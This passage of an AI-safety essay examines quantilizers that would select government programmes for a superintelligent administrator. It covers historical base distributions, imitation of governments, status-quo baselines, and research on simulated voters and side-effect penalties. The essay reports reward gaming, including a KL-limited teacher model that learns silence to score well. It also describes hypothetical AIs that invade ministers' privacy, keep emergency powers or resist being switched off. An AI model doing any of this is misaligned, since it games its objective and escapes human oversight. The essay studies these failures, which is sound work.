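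Other errors make them too low. An unintended famine does not meet the Early Warning Project's definition, however many people it kills. Weighting countries by population would probably raise the rate too, since the project finds that populous countries have had more mass killings. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, the project's assessment for 2025–26, ranks India fourth and China 27th. Part of the pattern may exist because a large country has more chances to pass a fixed threshold of 1,000 deaths, but a government for the whole world would have a larger population than any country.

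Leaving out the high-risk countries would lower the rate a lot. But an analyst would then have to argue that a civilization under a new kind of government resembles Denmark more than Chad, and could not settle that from the data.

### Why past averages understate the harm

A count of failures gives a massacre of 1,000 people the same weight as a war that kills millions, but the expected hidden harm depends on how large the failures are. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

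Clauset tested an old proposal by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson that the sizes of wars follow a power law. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−1.53. Under this law, about 30 per cent of the wars that reach a given number of deaths also reach ten times that number.

A power law has a finite average only if its exponent is above 2. With an exponent of 1.53, the average depends almost entirely on the size of the largest possible war. If no war could be deadlier than the Second World War, Clauset's formula implies an average of about 300,000 deaths for wars above the threshold. If the worst possible war were ten times as deadly, the average would be about 900,000. No amount of data on ordinary wars can show which figure is right.

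Cirillo and Taleb tried to estimate how far recorded averages fall below the true ones. They collected 565 events since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, mostly wars but also some violence by dictatorships against their own citizens. The data alone would imply an infinite average, which is impossible because no event can kill more people than exist. They stretched the scale so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted a standard model of heavy tails, and converted the result back.

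After scaling past deaths to today's population, they found that the true average was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded one, depending on the smallest event they included. For events above 145,000 deaths, the true average was 37 million and the recorded one was 18 million. The tail remained extremely heavy when they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger events. They acknowledge that scaling inflates the death tolls of ancient wars, but with unscaled deaths the true average was still at least 1.6 times the recorded one.

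If public programmes have a similar tail, an analyst who averages the recorded deaths will underestimate the expected hidden harm by a factor of two or three. At q = 0.1, the bound would then be 20 to 30 times the recorded average instead of ten times. The studies concern violent conflict, so applying their figures to programmes is a guess, although large famines suggest that policy disasters vary just as widely in size.

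Heavy tails also weaken the argument for using only recent history. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about once every six years between 1823 and 1939 and once every 13 years between 1940 and 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the later period. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

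Clauset stresses that the data are compatible with a modest real improvement, and that other evidence supports one. But if a base distribution is drawn only from the years since 1945, much of its apparent safety could be due to luck, and a quantilizer would multiply the risk that its designers had missed.

### The Great Leap Forward as a draw

China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, is the real-world counterpart of the quota programme in the earlier food example. The government merged farms into huge communes, moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and construction, and pressed local officials for record harvests, which they competed to report. It announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, 92 per cent more than the 1957 harvest of about 195 million, and later revised the 1958 figure to about 200 million.

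The state collected grain based on these reports. Its purchases rose from about a quarter of the harvest in 1957 to about two-fifths of a smaller harvest in 1959, though it later sold some of the grain back to villages. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

Suppose a base distribution contains 100 equally weighted farm programmes from the historical record, including the Great Leap Forward, and the proxy score is growth in reported grain output after a year. The Great Leap ranks first because its reported harvest roughly doubled, and no programme with honest reporting comes close to that in a large country. An imitator picks it 1 per cent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it 10 per cent of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always picks it. With a toll of 30 million, the expected number of deaths from the Great Leap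 rises from 300,000 to 3 million and then to 30 million, the most the cost bound allows at each value of q.

Thirty million people were nearly 5 per cent of China's population. The same share of the world's population today would be about 380 million.

Scoring the programme at a different date would reverse the ranking. By 1960 the harvest had fallen well below its 1957 level, so a score based on corrected output after three years would put the programme near the bottom, where even mild selection would discard it. Old cases have this advantage because analysts can score them with figures that nobody had at the time. The AI would not have such figures for a new programme of the same type, and would have to score it by its own forecasts or by early reports.

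The correction can also take a long time. Demographers could not estimate the Great Leap's death toll with any confidence until China published the results of its 1982 census. A record compiled in 1965 might have listed the Great Leap as a success hampered by bad weather. Similarly, someone who consulted the record in 1957 would not have found the worst results of Soviet collectivization, the model for much of Chinese farm policy. The Soviet government had denied the famine of 1932–33 and suppressed the 1937 census, which showed millions fewer people than officials had forecast.

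By then several other communist states had copied Soviet collectivization. In a distribution based on how often policies were adopted, each copy made collectivization more probable, whatever it had done to the people who first lived under it.

### Old policies with a new executor

Even a complete and accurate record would describe what policies did when human governments carried them out. Many laws have been tolerable partly because states enforced them badly. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain, needs 60 to eat, and owes the state 50. If the villagers hide 15 of the tonnes they owe, they keep 65 and nobody starves. The record then shows a heavy tax that people survived. An AI that measures every field from above would collect all 50 tonnes under the same law, leaving the village 10 tonnes short of what it needs to eat.

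Limits on rulers may also depend on the rulers' weakness. Elkins and colleagues explain the survival of constitutions by the choices of ambitious executives, who are less likely to break the rules when others can punish them. Judges, generals and civil servants can punish an executive because the executive needs their cooperation. A government that ran on a superintelligence would need much less cooperation, so a constitution that restrained presidents for two centuries might barely restrain such a government.

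Technology also increases the maximum possible harm. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, no conflict killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population. They observe that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia, whereas a modern war could affect everyone.

The best argument on the other side comes from Clauset's finding that the frequency and size of wars fit one unchanging pattern from 1823 to 2003, even though population, trade, medicine and weapons changed greatly. Perhaps the record of government is similarly robust. But Clauset has no explanation for this stability, so it is hard to say what would end it. People also fought all of those wars and decided when to stop, whereas here an AI would set policy.

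The cost bound applies to the harm a programme would do now, but the historical record only shows the harm it did in the past. If new conditions made every programme at most m times as harmful as before, the AI's expected hidden cost would be at most m/q times the historical average. With m = 5 and q = 0.1, that is a factor of 50. But no finite m covers a policy that was harmless in the past and would do harm now. For example, a law that requires everyone to register their address with a village clerk may have hurt nobody for a hundred years, but a superintelligence that kept the register could use it to find anyone in the country within a second.

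## Imitating human governments

No government on record has written a programme for a state in which a superintelligence carries out the laws, but a model that imitates a government could write one. Developers would train the model on laws, budgets, debates and cabinet papers until it could predict what a particular government would do next. They would then describe the country's present situation and have the model draft many ten-year programmes, and the AI would choose among them by quantilization.

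Nobody has lived under these programmes, so the case for their safety has to be indirect. It assumes that the government is tolerably safe and that the imitator behaves like the government. If both assumptions hold, the cost bound limits how much harm selection can add. Most of the problems are with the second assumption.

### Which government, and how much of it

No existing government runs a whole civilization. The United Nations cannot tax people or pass laws that bind them directly, so developers would have to base the imitation on a scaled-up national government or a combination of several. Their choice would affect even routine decisions. An AI imitating the Swiss government would send many questions to the cantons or to a referendum, while one imitating a one-party state would settle them in a committee.

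Developers also have to decide which parts of the government the AI should imitate. Suppose 2 per cent of the drafts that officials write would let the police detain people without trial. Parliament rejects half of these drafts, and the courts strike down nine-tenths of the rest. If every other draft goes through, about 0.1 per cent of the surviving laws allow detention without trial. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that imitates only the officials could choose such a law up to 20 per cent of the time, while one that imitates the whole process could choose it at most about 1 per cent of the time.

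This is a good reason to include parliament, the courts and the press, but these institutions are harder to imitate than officials. Real courts often learn about a law's effects from the people it has hurt, while a simulated court would hear only from simulated victims, whose complaints would come from the AI's own forecasts.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) model a wider policy process in *GPS-Bench*. They collected 1,233 official measures on AI and built simulated actors from votes, lobbying disclosures, company filings and other public records. One of their cases is the October 2022 US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, allied countries rearranged their supply, and China responded with its own controls. An imitator that modeled only the American officials would miss these responses.

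Le and colleagues trained models on measures from before 2024 and tested on later ones. A single model fine-tuned on the records best predicted whom a measure would help or harm, and splitting the work among interacting agents did not improve on it. A simulated society of ministers, judges and lobbyists may therefore be no more accurate than one well-trained model, although the society's reasoning is easier to inspect.

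### Where the spread comes from

A quantilizer needs a range of options, and a very accurate imitator might not supply one. A reader of Taylor's work raised this problem in 2019. If a model imitates a government accurately enough, it will predict a single decision with near certainty, and any other options it produces will reflect its own errors rather than anything the government might have done.

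Suppose the model assigns 99 per cent probability to the food programme the cabinet is about to adopt and, by mistake, 1 per cent to other programmes. If those other programmes all score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 still picks the cabinet's programme 90 per cent of the time. At q = 0.02 it does so half the time, and at q = 0.01 it picks only from the model's mistakes.

The reply was that people often pass over a plan because they never thought of it, not because they considered it and rejected it. Small accidents affect what they think of. The model could therefore predict the same decision many times under slightly different conditions, such as a reordered list of options, a warmer room, or a random word the person has just thought of.

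For a cabinet, the equivalents might be the order of the agenda, which adviser speaks first, or which minister is ill that day. Some political accidents have large effects. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by winning Florida by 537 votes, so a small change in turnout could have produced a different administration with different programmes. Real parties and voters would have backed those programmes, which makes them better candidates for a base distribution than a model's errors.

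But developers would have to vary only conditions that don't affect how good a decision is. The person who proposed the method acknowledged that the room's temperature affects whether wearing a jacket is a good idea. Similarly, varying the harvest forecast would produce programmes suited to a harvest the country isn't going to have.

That restriction creates a different problem, because the AI may select policies that ministers would choose only by accident. If ministers choose output quotas only when quotas come first on the agenda, for example, they have no good reason for choosing them. At q = 0.01, the AI would in effect search for the 1 per cent of imagined meetings in which such accidents led ministers to agree to high-scoring policies. This resembles a human adviser manipulating the cabinet by trying a hundred ways of framing a proposal until the cabinet accepts it.

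The developers also choose how much to vary the simulated government's circumstances. If they change only the agenda, the simulated cabinet might adopt the same programme 999 times in 1,000. If they also change the last election result, it might do so 400 times in 1,000. Either choice is a defensible reading of what the government "could have done", but the two give very different base distributions.

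### How faithfully models imitate politicians and voters

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had language models simulate how 710 members of the parliament voted in 47 important votes from 2024. The best-performing model received each member's personal details, such as age, country and party, along with anonymized speeches from the debate. Over 27,770 individual votes, it reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. Always guessing "for" would have scored 0.666, because members voted for the proposals 77 per cent of the time. The model therefore closed about 38 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

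The model predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions, and it was least accurate for the groups at the far left and far right. When it was given no identity to play, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals. That number fell to 32 when the researchers replaced the speeches with ones that argued the opposite, so changing the speeches alone could change its vote. An imitator with these tendencies would understate opposition in parliament, which helps stop harmful laws.

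Some systems do better at predicting votes. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) reports that the Political Actor Agent predicted American legislators' roll-call votes with 91.8 per cent accuracy. But voting means choosing between two or three answers to an existing bill, while a quantilizer needs an imitator that can write the bills, with the right probability for each. Accuracy on votes is weak evidence that a system can do this. The same paper describes a test of drafting compromises, built from 2,225 European Parliament records, in which models without special steering leaned towards the positions of dominant parties.

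The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of society. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states in the 2024 American presidential election. It reproduced the outcome, but *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) notes that the results were unstable across three leading models of the time. If two models imitating the same electorate disagree, at least one of them is a poor base distribution, and nobody would know which before the election.

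The most thorough recent test concerns public opinion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) put eight policy questions from two national surveys to 640 fictional Koreans, using GPT-6-sol as the main model and five others as checks. Across demographic groups, the simulated share choosing a given answer differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. On one housing question, 98 per cent of the simulated citizens took a position that only 53 per cent of real respondents held. The simulation matched the direction of differences between groups in the surveys in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

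The simulated citizens were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two simulated citizens with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real respondents. These are the rates one would expect if each group chose among about two equally likely pairs of answers in the simulation and between 12 and 25 in reality.

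When a base distribution loses diversity, it loses programmes that real people support, so its coverage falls. It also loses unusual failures, so a sample of drafts looks safer than the government it imitates. Developers could make the model's output more random, but Jang and colleagues found an average gap of 31 points even with more random sampling, and the extra variety did not match the variety among people.

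Parliaments and cabinets also change their minds through discussion. Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated citizens, three on each side of a question, debate for three rounds. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the participants switched sides, and they gave reasons and responded to each other, much as people do. The researchers then repeated the experiment without letting participants see what the others wrote. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as before. Much of the apparent persuasion was the model drifting towards positions it would have reached without discussion.

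They also built agents from the survey answers of 498 participants in South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed.

Evidence about leaders in crises is weaker still. Researchers have used language models to simulate escalation between states, but Le and colleagues point out that such studies judge the simulated behaviour by whether it looks plausible, not by comparing it with what governments did. They cite a review of 35 studies with simulated agents, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. Better tests would be hard to design because severe crises are rare, and a model's training data may already include how the famous ones ended. The base distribution is therefore least reliable for decisions in which a mistake could kill the most people.

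### An imitator in an unprecedented situation

Better models may fix many of these faults. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that remains even when the imitator reasons perfectly. The AI in the paper seeks a high score while staying close, in KL divergence, to an imitator of trusted people.

A well-trained imitator gives high probability to whatever the officials do, but it may also give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose an imitator matches a government exactly, except that it gives 1 per cent of its probability to programmes the government would never adopt. Its error by the usual measure is tiny, less than 0.02 bits, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might draw only from that 1 per cent.

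In familiar situations, data can reduce the probability that an imitator reserves for actions officials would refuse. If officials have had 10,000 chances to cancel an election and have never done so, the imitator can make cancellation very improbable. In a new situation it has no such evidence, so a careful imitator has to assign some probability to many responses, including some that the officials would refuse.

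Cohen and colleagues formally define an ideal imitator of government officials, which considers every computer program that could be producing the officials' behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial probability, so simpler explanations start out more probable. The imitator then drops the programs that fit the record of their behaviour badly.

Any program that describes the officials well can be extended with an instruction that, once machines write most of the laws, it should do whatever raises reported output most. Until then, the longer program makes the same predictions as the original, so past data cannot count against it. Its only disadvantage is its length. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the imitator must give the longer program about a millionth of the original's probability.

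Their main theorem generalizes this. Once something unprecedented happens, some decision rule scores as close to the maximum as one likes while staying near the imitator. Its KL divergence from the imitator, summed over all its later decisions, is at most about the combined length of three short programs plus a small constant. One program computes the score, one recognizes the new event, and one computes a number that fixes how close to the maximum the rule must come. The bound does not depend on how safely the officials behaved or how long the AI keeps acting.

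A quantilizer is better protected than the systems in the theorem. If an instruction is 20 bits long, a quantilizer that makes one draw at q = 0.1 could follow it about once in 100,000 draws, while a rule with the same average divergence, 3.3 bits, could follow it about 20 per cent of the time. A realistic instruction would be longer because it would have to include a method of planning. At 200 bits, its probability would be around one in 10⁶⁰, and a quantilizer making a single draw would still be very unlikely to follow it.

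About 60 successive draws at q = 0.1 could multiply the probability of a sequence by 10⁶⁰. The theorem is therefore a much greater threat to an AI that selects every law separately than to one that draws a whole programme once a decade.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which also served as the imitator. They trained an AI to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, as rated from 0 to 1 by a separate program. They limited the AI's KL divergence from the original model to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. A quantilizer has these divergences when it keeps about one option in 22,000 or one in 485 million, respectively.

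The AI learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get empty replies from the student, and the program reliably scored those as neutral, at 0.5. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With the larger budget, the AI also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

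Real teachers would hardly ever keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The researchers doubt that this happens in even one in 22,000 recorded conversations. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original teacher over the 20-nat version in 88.7 per cent of pairs, and over the 10-nat version in 84.7 per cent.

The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out, and the AI exploited it. But the theorem's behaviour is simple because it earns a high score, whereas silence was simple for other reasons, and the conversation contained no striking new event. The selection was also far stronger than q = 0.1. Still, the experiment shows that it can take little to push a good imitator into a self-sustaining pattern that the humans it imitates would avoid. For example,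 if a simulated government has skipped three budget debates, the imitator may reasonably predict that it will skip the fourth.

### How often a society meets something new

More data helps surprisingly little. Cohen and colleagues prove that as an imitator's experience grows, the complexity of the simplest event it has yet to see grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

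Records of government programmes allow a rough estimate of how often a new situation would call for a type of programme not in the records. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that the chance that the next case is of a new type is about equal to the share of past cases whose type occurred only once. If 50 of 1,000 recorded programmes were one of a kind, about 5 per cent of new situations would call for an unrecorded type. Over 20 new programmes, the chance of needing at least one unrecorded type would be 64 per cent.

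This estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, but it would not in a society run by a superintelligence. If growth sped up a hundredfold, a ten-year programme would span as much change as a thousand years at today's pace. The first year in which machines do most of the work would be unprecedented, as would the first time a machine designs a cure for a new disease within a day. Many such events can be described in a few words, as the theorem requires.

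The AI's own decisions would cause much of the novelty. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem with a system that learns to recognize tanks. Once an enemy knows the system is in use, it disguises its tanks, so the new images no longer resemble the training images. People would likewise adapt to an AI that sets their taxes, and the officials in the training data never governed people who were adapting to an AI.

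### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which Michael Cohen developed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of how the officials behave. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any explanation in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100 per cent, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human what to do.

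The table shows three equally plausible models of how a government would respond to a sudden food shortage.

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ordinary imitator (average) | Cautious imitator (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release stored grain | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Ration food | 38% | 30% | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| Suspend elections and seize farms | 2% | 20% | 0 | 7% | 0 |
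| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

If seizing farms scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will always choose it when using the ordinary imitator. The quantilizer will never choose it when using the cautious imitator, because one plausible model rules out seizing farms.

The guarantee is that, if the true description of the officials stays in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the officials themselves would. The true description stays there with high probability if the rule for keeping explanations is lenient enough. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a KL limit relative to the cautious imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the officials. The same reasoning extends to a quantilizer that treats asking for help as one of its options:

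Q(a) ≤ (lowest plausible probability of a)/q ≤ (officials' true probability of a)/q

The cost bound then applies to the real government as well as to a model of it, as the proposal requires.

Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator for realistic problems. Training several models and taking the minimum may be a step towards doing so, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the same explanation might be missing from all the models. Taylor and colleagues describe an older family of methods that produce an answer only when all plausible hypotheses agree. Efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees fail if none of the hypotheses is right.

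Requests for help become rarer over time. The cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite total, however long the AI runs. But the probability of a request could still be about 10 per cent at the thousandth decision and 1 per cent at the millionth, which would mean roughly 15,000 requests over the first million decisions. The requests would also cluster in new situations, where the officials have no experience either. If a minister has only an hour to consider a technology that appeared last week, the minister's answer may be no safer than the imitator's guess.

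### The motives that come with the behaviour

Even a perfect imitator copies decisions that people made for political reasons. Suppose a government pays for sea walls in only 2 per cent of its programmes, because the cost falls before the next election and the benefit comes 20 years later. If the score counts lives saved over 50 years, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 will choose a programme that includes sea walls, but it may also make other dangers up to 50 times as likely. If the score covers only the next four years, selection will tend to remove the sea walls altogether.

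An AI that imitates human governments would also reproduce the influence of organized interests. Chipmakers lobbied over the 2022 export controls, and an imitator trained on many such episodes would learn that large industries tend to get exemptions. It could keep writing exemptions into its programmes even when no company had lobbied for them, because laws usually contain them.

Neglect of outsiders is harder to correct, since it may be present in nearly the whole distribution. Governments that face a food shortage often ban grain exports, which lowers prices at home and raises them abroad. A world government has no foreign countries, but an AI that imitates national governments might still treat some places as if they didn't count, and a score based on total output would not show this.

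People not yet born cannot vote. A government that discounts future harm by 3 per cent a year treats a death a century from now as about a twentieth of a death today. If every programme in the base distribution reflects that rate, changing q won't help, because the AI can only choose among programmes that share the fault.

Some political motives, however, protect the public. Ministers who expect to face voters have a strong reason to prevent famines, and many officials obey court orders out of habit. An AI that imitates them would act the same way even though voters couldn't remove it, which is an advantage over any system that only maximizes a score.

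The advantage depends on what the developers tell the model. If they describe a country with competitive elections, the model will predict how politicians behave when they can be voted out. But if they truthfully describe a country where an AI carries out every order and nobody can vote it out, an accurate model will predict how politicians behave when they have nothing to fear, so a more accurate model could be more dangerous.

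### Imitating a better government than any that exists

The AI could instead imitate a government with better information and more time. Taylor and colleagues discuss the goal of doing what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. They argue that if an AI pursued this goal correctly, the result would be no worse than if the trusted person had the AI's abilities. The equivalent for a society might be a parliament whose members had studied a question for ten years with honest experts in every field.

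Developers could try to imitate a human government by giving a language model a heading such as "Final report of the assembly after ten years of study" and letting it write the report. Carey warns that a prompted model is like a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. This is because conditioning on text that has probability p can multiply the probability of anything else by up to 1/p. If the heading has a probability of one in a billion, that factor could be as high as a billion.

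That worst case is probably too pessimistic. Most of a prompt's improbability comes from harmless details such as names, dates and wording, which don't make dangerous programmes more likely. But asking for exceptional ability does carry some risk. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a model that imitates a brilliant biologist and invents something very useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Similarly, a brilliant government could make mistakes that an ordinary one would lack the skill to make.

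Another option is to simulate the ten years of study, but the Korean experiments suggest what would go wrong. On six of seven questions, rooms ended with similar opinions whether they began with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. Sometimes they ended with a majority for a position that no participant had held at the start. On five of the seven questions, real public opinion lay outside the range of the rooms' final opinions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* also cites a study in which simulated debates drifted to the left even when the participants had opposing identities. More rounds of debate would leave more time for this drift, so after ten simulated years an assembly's conclusions might reflect the model's own opinions instead of those of the people it was meant to represent.

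Predictions of an idealized government also can't be checked against a real one, because no parliament has spent ten years on a question with perfect advice. Taylor and colleagues mention a training method in which a second system tries to tell imitations from real human answers. If that system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. For an idealized government, the second system would have no real answers to compare with, and the imitator could more easily produce a persuasive report than a wise one.

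Taylor and colleagues also warn that an AI whose goal is to find out what a trusted person would have decided might operate on the person's brain to get a better answer. A milder political version would be an AI that reads every minister's private messages to improve its predictions.

Improving the real government and then imitating it seems safer. Officials could use AI advisers, take longer over important questions and consult panels of citizens, and developers could train the next imitator on the resulting decisions. This keeps people in the process and produces actual evidence, though slowly. But if the advisers are themselves quantilizers, selection compounds with every round of advice and retraining.

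Better information would correct some inherited faults more than others. A cabinet that wrongly believes quotas raise harvests can learn that they don't, but information wouldn't correct one that knows an export ban will starve people abroad and adopts it anyway because those people cannot vote. To remove that second fault, developers would have to decide for themselves whom the idealized government answers to, since imitating human governments doesn't settle this.

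## Starting from the status quo

Starting from the status quo can mean assuming that present policies continue, that they vary slightly, or that the AI does nothing, and each meaning gives a different base distribution. Building the distribution from history or imitation requires choosing which governments to count. Starting from present policy seems to avoid that choice, since the society has only one current set of policies. It also provides current evidence of harm, because the people a policy is harming can still complain about it.

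### Three meanings

If the status quo means continuing present policies, the base distribution assigns 100 per cent probability to one programme. A quantilizer then picks that programme at every value of q, whatever its score. This definition is still ambiguous. Suppose a law exempts the first $10,000 of income from tax and prices rise by 5 per cent a year. After ten years, an unchanged exemption would have lost 39 per cent of its purchasing power. Continuing the policy could mean keeping the figure at $10,000 or raising it with prices.

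If policies may vary slightly, the quantilizer has something to choose from, but the present does not determine how probable each variation is. Someone has to add a rule for that. One simple rule halves the probability with each step away from present policy:

γ(a) ∝ 2^(−d(a))

Here d(a) is the distance in steps. With one programme at each distance, the present programme gets 50 per cent of the probability, the next gets 25 per cent, and a programme 20 steps away gets about one in two million, so a bold reform would have very poor coverage. If the score rises with distance, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always moves at least three steps.

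The rule also needs a way to measure distance from the status quo. Suppose a food programme costs $10 billion a year and includes a famine-warning office that costs $5 million. If distance is measured in money, closing the office is a twentieth as large a change as adding 1 per cent to the programme's budget. If it is measured in words, deleting "not" from a law that reads "officials may not seize seed grain" is about the smallest change possible.

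Physical measures do no better. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who studies such measures, told the podcast AXRP that a useful one probably cannot be independent of human values. Whoever defines a "slight" change to a food programme therefore has to decide what matters about the programme.

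The developers could copy the size of changes that governments usually make. Budgets, for example, change little in most years and a great deal in a few. But they would still have to choose which governments to count.

The third meaning, that the AI does nothing, can differ sharply from the first. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, imagine a chemical in the water supply that slowly damages people's brains. Intelligence will fall if nothing is done, so keeping it at its present level requires a treatment. Similarly, if a country's soil is eroding, someone has to act to keep harvests from shrinking.

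### Baselines in research on side effects

AI safety researchers faced the same choice when they tried to prevent side effects, which are changes an AI makes that its task does not require. A robot crossing a room should go around a vase instead of knocking it over. One common method gives the AI this goal:

score − λ × (difference between the actual state and a baseline state)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. As in the pandemic simulation, the AI is a restrained maximizer, not a quantilizer, but the baseline is still a trusted reference point. Researchers have studied three main candidates for the baseline.

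The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began. It gives the AI a reason to stop people from changing anything. If a person is about to eat sushi, the AI may take it away, because uneaten sushi is closer to the starting state. Similarly, a government that followed this baseline would have a reason to stop a town from moving its market. Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because it would lead to stagnation.

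The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted. The person gets to eat the sushi, since that would have happened anyway. However, the AI may undo its own useful work. In one example, it earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls. It then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing. An AI that earned its reward for ending an epidemic on the day the epidemic ended would have a similar reason to reverse the effects, including the survival of the people it saved.

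The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, a safe vase becomes the new default, so the AI leaves it alone. But harm the AI has already set in motion also becomes part of the default. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an AI that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The AI is penalized for this predicted harm when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. After that, a broken vase is the default, so the AI has no reason to go back and close the door.

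In another of Krakovna's examples, a self-driving car accelerates towards its destination. If it does nothing further, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The AI incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking might count as a side effect. A baseline that starts from the parked car gives the AI a reason to brake.

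An AI that sets policy could make the same mistake with emergency powers. It might take them to control an epidemic and count their dangers only when it took them. When the epidemic ended, doing nothing would leave the powers in force, and giving them up would count as a change from the status quo.

For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend measuring from the start. Krakovna suggests preventing harmful reversals by rewarding the AI for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for rescuing it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a continuing reward gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off. They add that many tasks have no clear end. Governing is one of those tasks, and nobody could list all the good consequences that the AI should leave in place from a public health programme.

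### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues also question whether inaction is safe. A cleaning robot can stop at any time, but an AI driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops steering. Measuring from the moment the AI starts does not help if the car was already moving when the AI took over from a human driver. Experts could design a safe fallback by hand, but this is slow and not always feasible. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

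A society that depends on its AI administrator is in the same position as the passengers in that car. Suppose the AI schedules every train and truck that brings food to the cities, where shops hold three days' supply. If it stops and no one takes over, the shelves will be empty on the fourth day. In the AI's first year, the officials who used to do the scheduling could take over again, but after 30 years most of them would have retired. Inaction would then be far more dangerous, even though no law had changed.

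Human governments also have to decide what happens when they don't act. If Spain's parliament does not pass a budget, the old one stays in force, but if the United States Congress does not pass one, parts of the federal government close. Belgium went 541 days without a new government in 2010 and 2011, while a caretaker cabinet kept public services running. An AI could have a caretaker mode, in which it kept supplying food and power and started nothing new. Developers would have to design that mode and keep updating it, so the inaction baseline would be a policy that someone had chosen.

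Lindner and colleagues want a baseline to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues say it represents only what happens by default, which may be bad, and that its purpose is to avoid blaming the AI for harm it did not cause. Such a baseline is reasonable for a penalty, but a quantilizer draws its actions from the base distribution, so that distribution needs to be safe.

The cost bound can conceal this problem. Taylor's definition measures harm against doing nothing, so inaction has a hidden cost of zero. A base distribution that always produced inaction would satisfy the bound at every value of q, even if it left shops empty.

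### A reference point that moves

After an AI has governed for ten years, the status quo is partly the result of its own decisions. If the base distribution follows present policy, each decision shifts the starting point for the next, which is another way for choices to compound. The alternative is to measure every change against the policy in place on a fixed date.

Suppose citizens can appeal every government decision in court, and a rule lets the AI reduce the share open to appeal by at most a tenth from the reference point. The table shows the lowest share the rule allows at the end of each period.

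| Reference point | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Moves every 20 years | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| Moves every 10 years | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| Moves every year | 12% | 1.5% | 0.003% |

Small steps offer little protection if they come quickly. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended gradual change, but according to Davis's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, he acknowledged that a fast series of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than rare large ones.

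A fixed date stops the drift but becomes less suitable as the world changes. A reference point set in 1926 would predate both the discovery of penicillin and French women's right to vote, which they gained in 1944. Naiff and Goel warn that returning to an old reference point could badly hurt people who have made decisions that rely on changes since then. If the AI drained a marsh 40 years ago and a town now stands there, restoring the marsh would flood the town.

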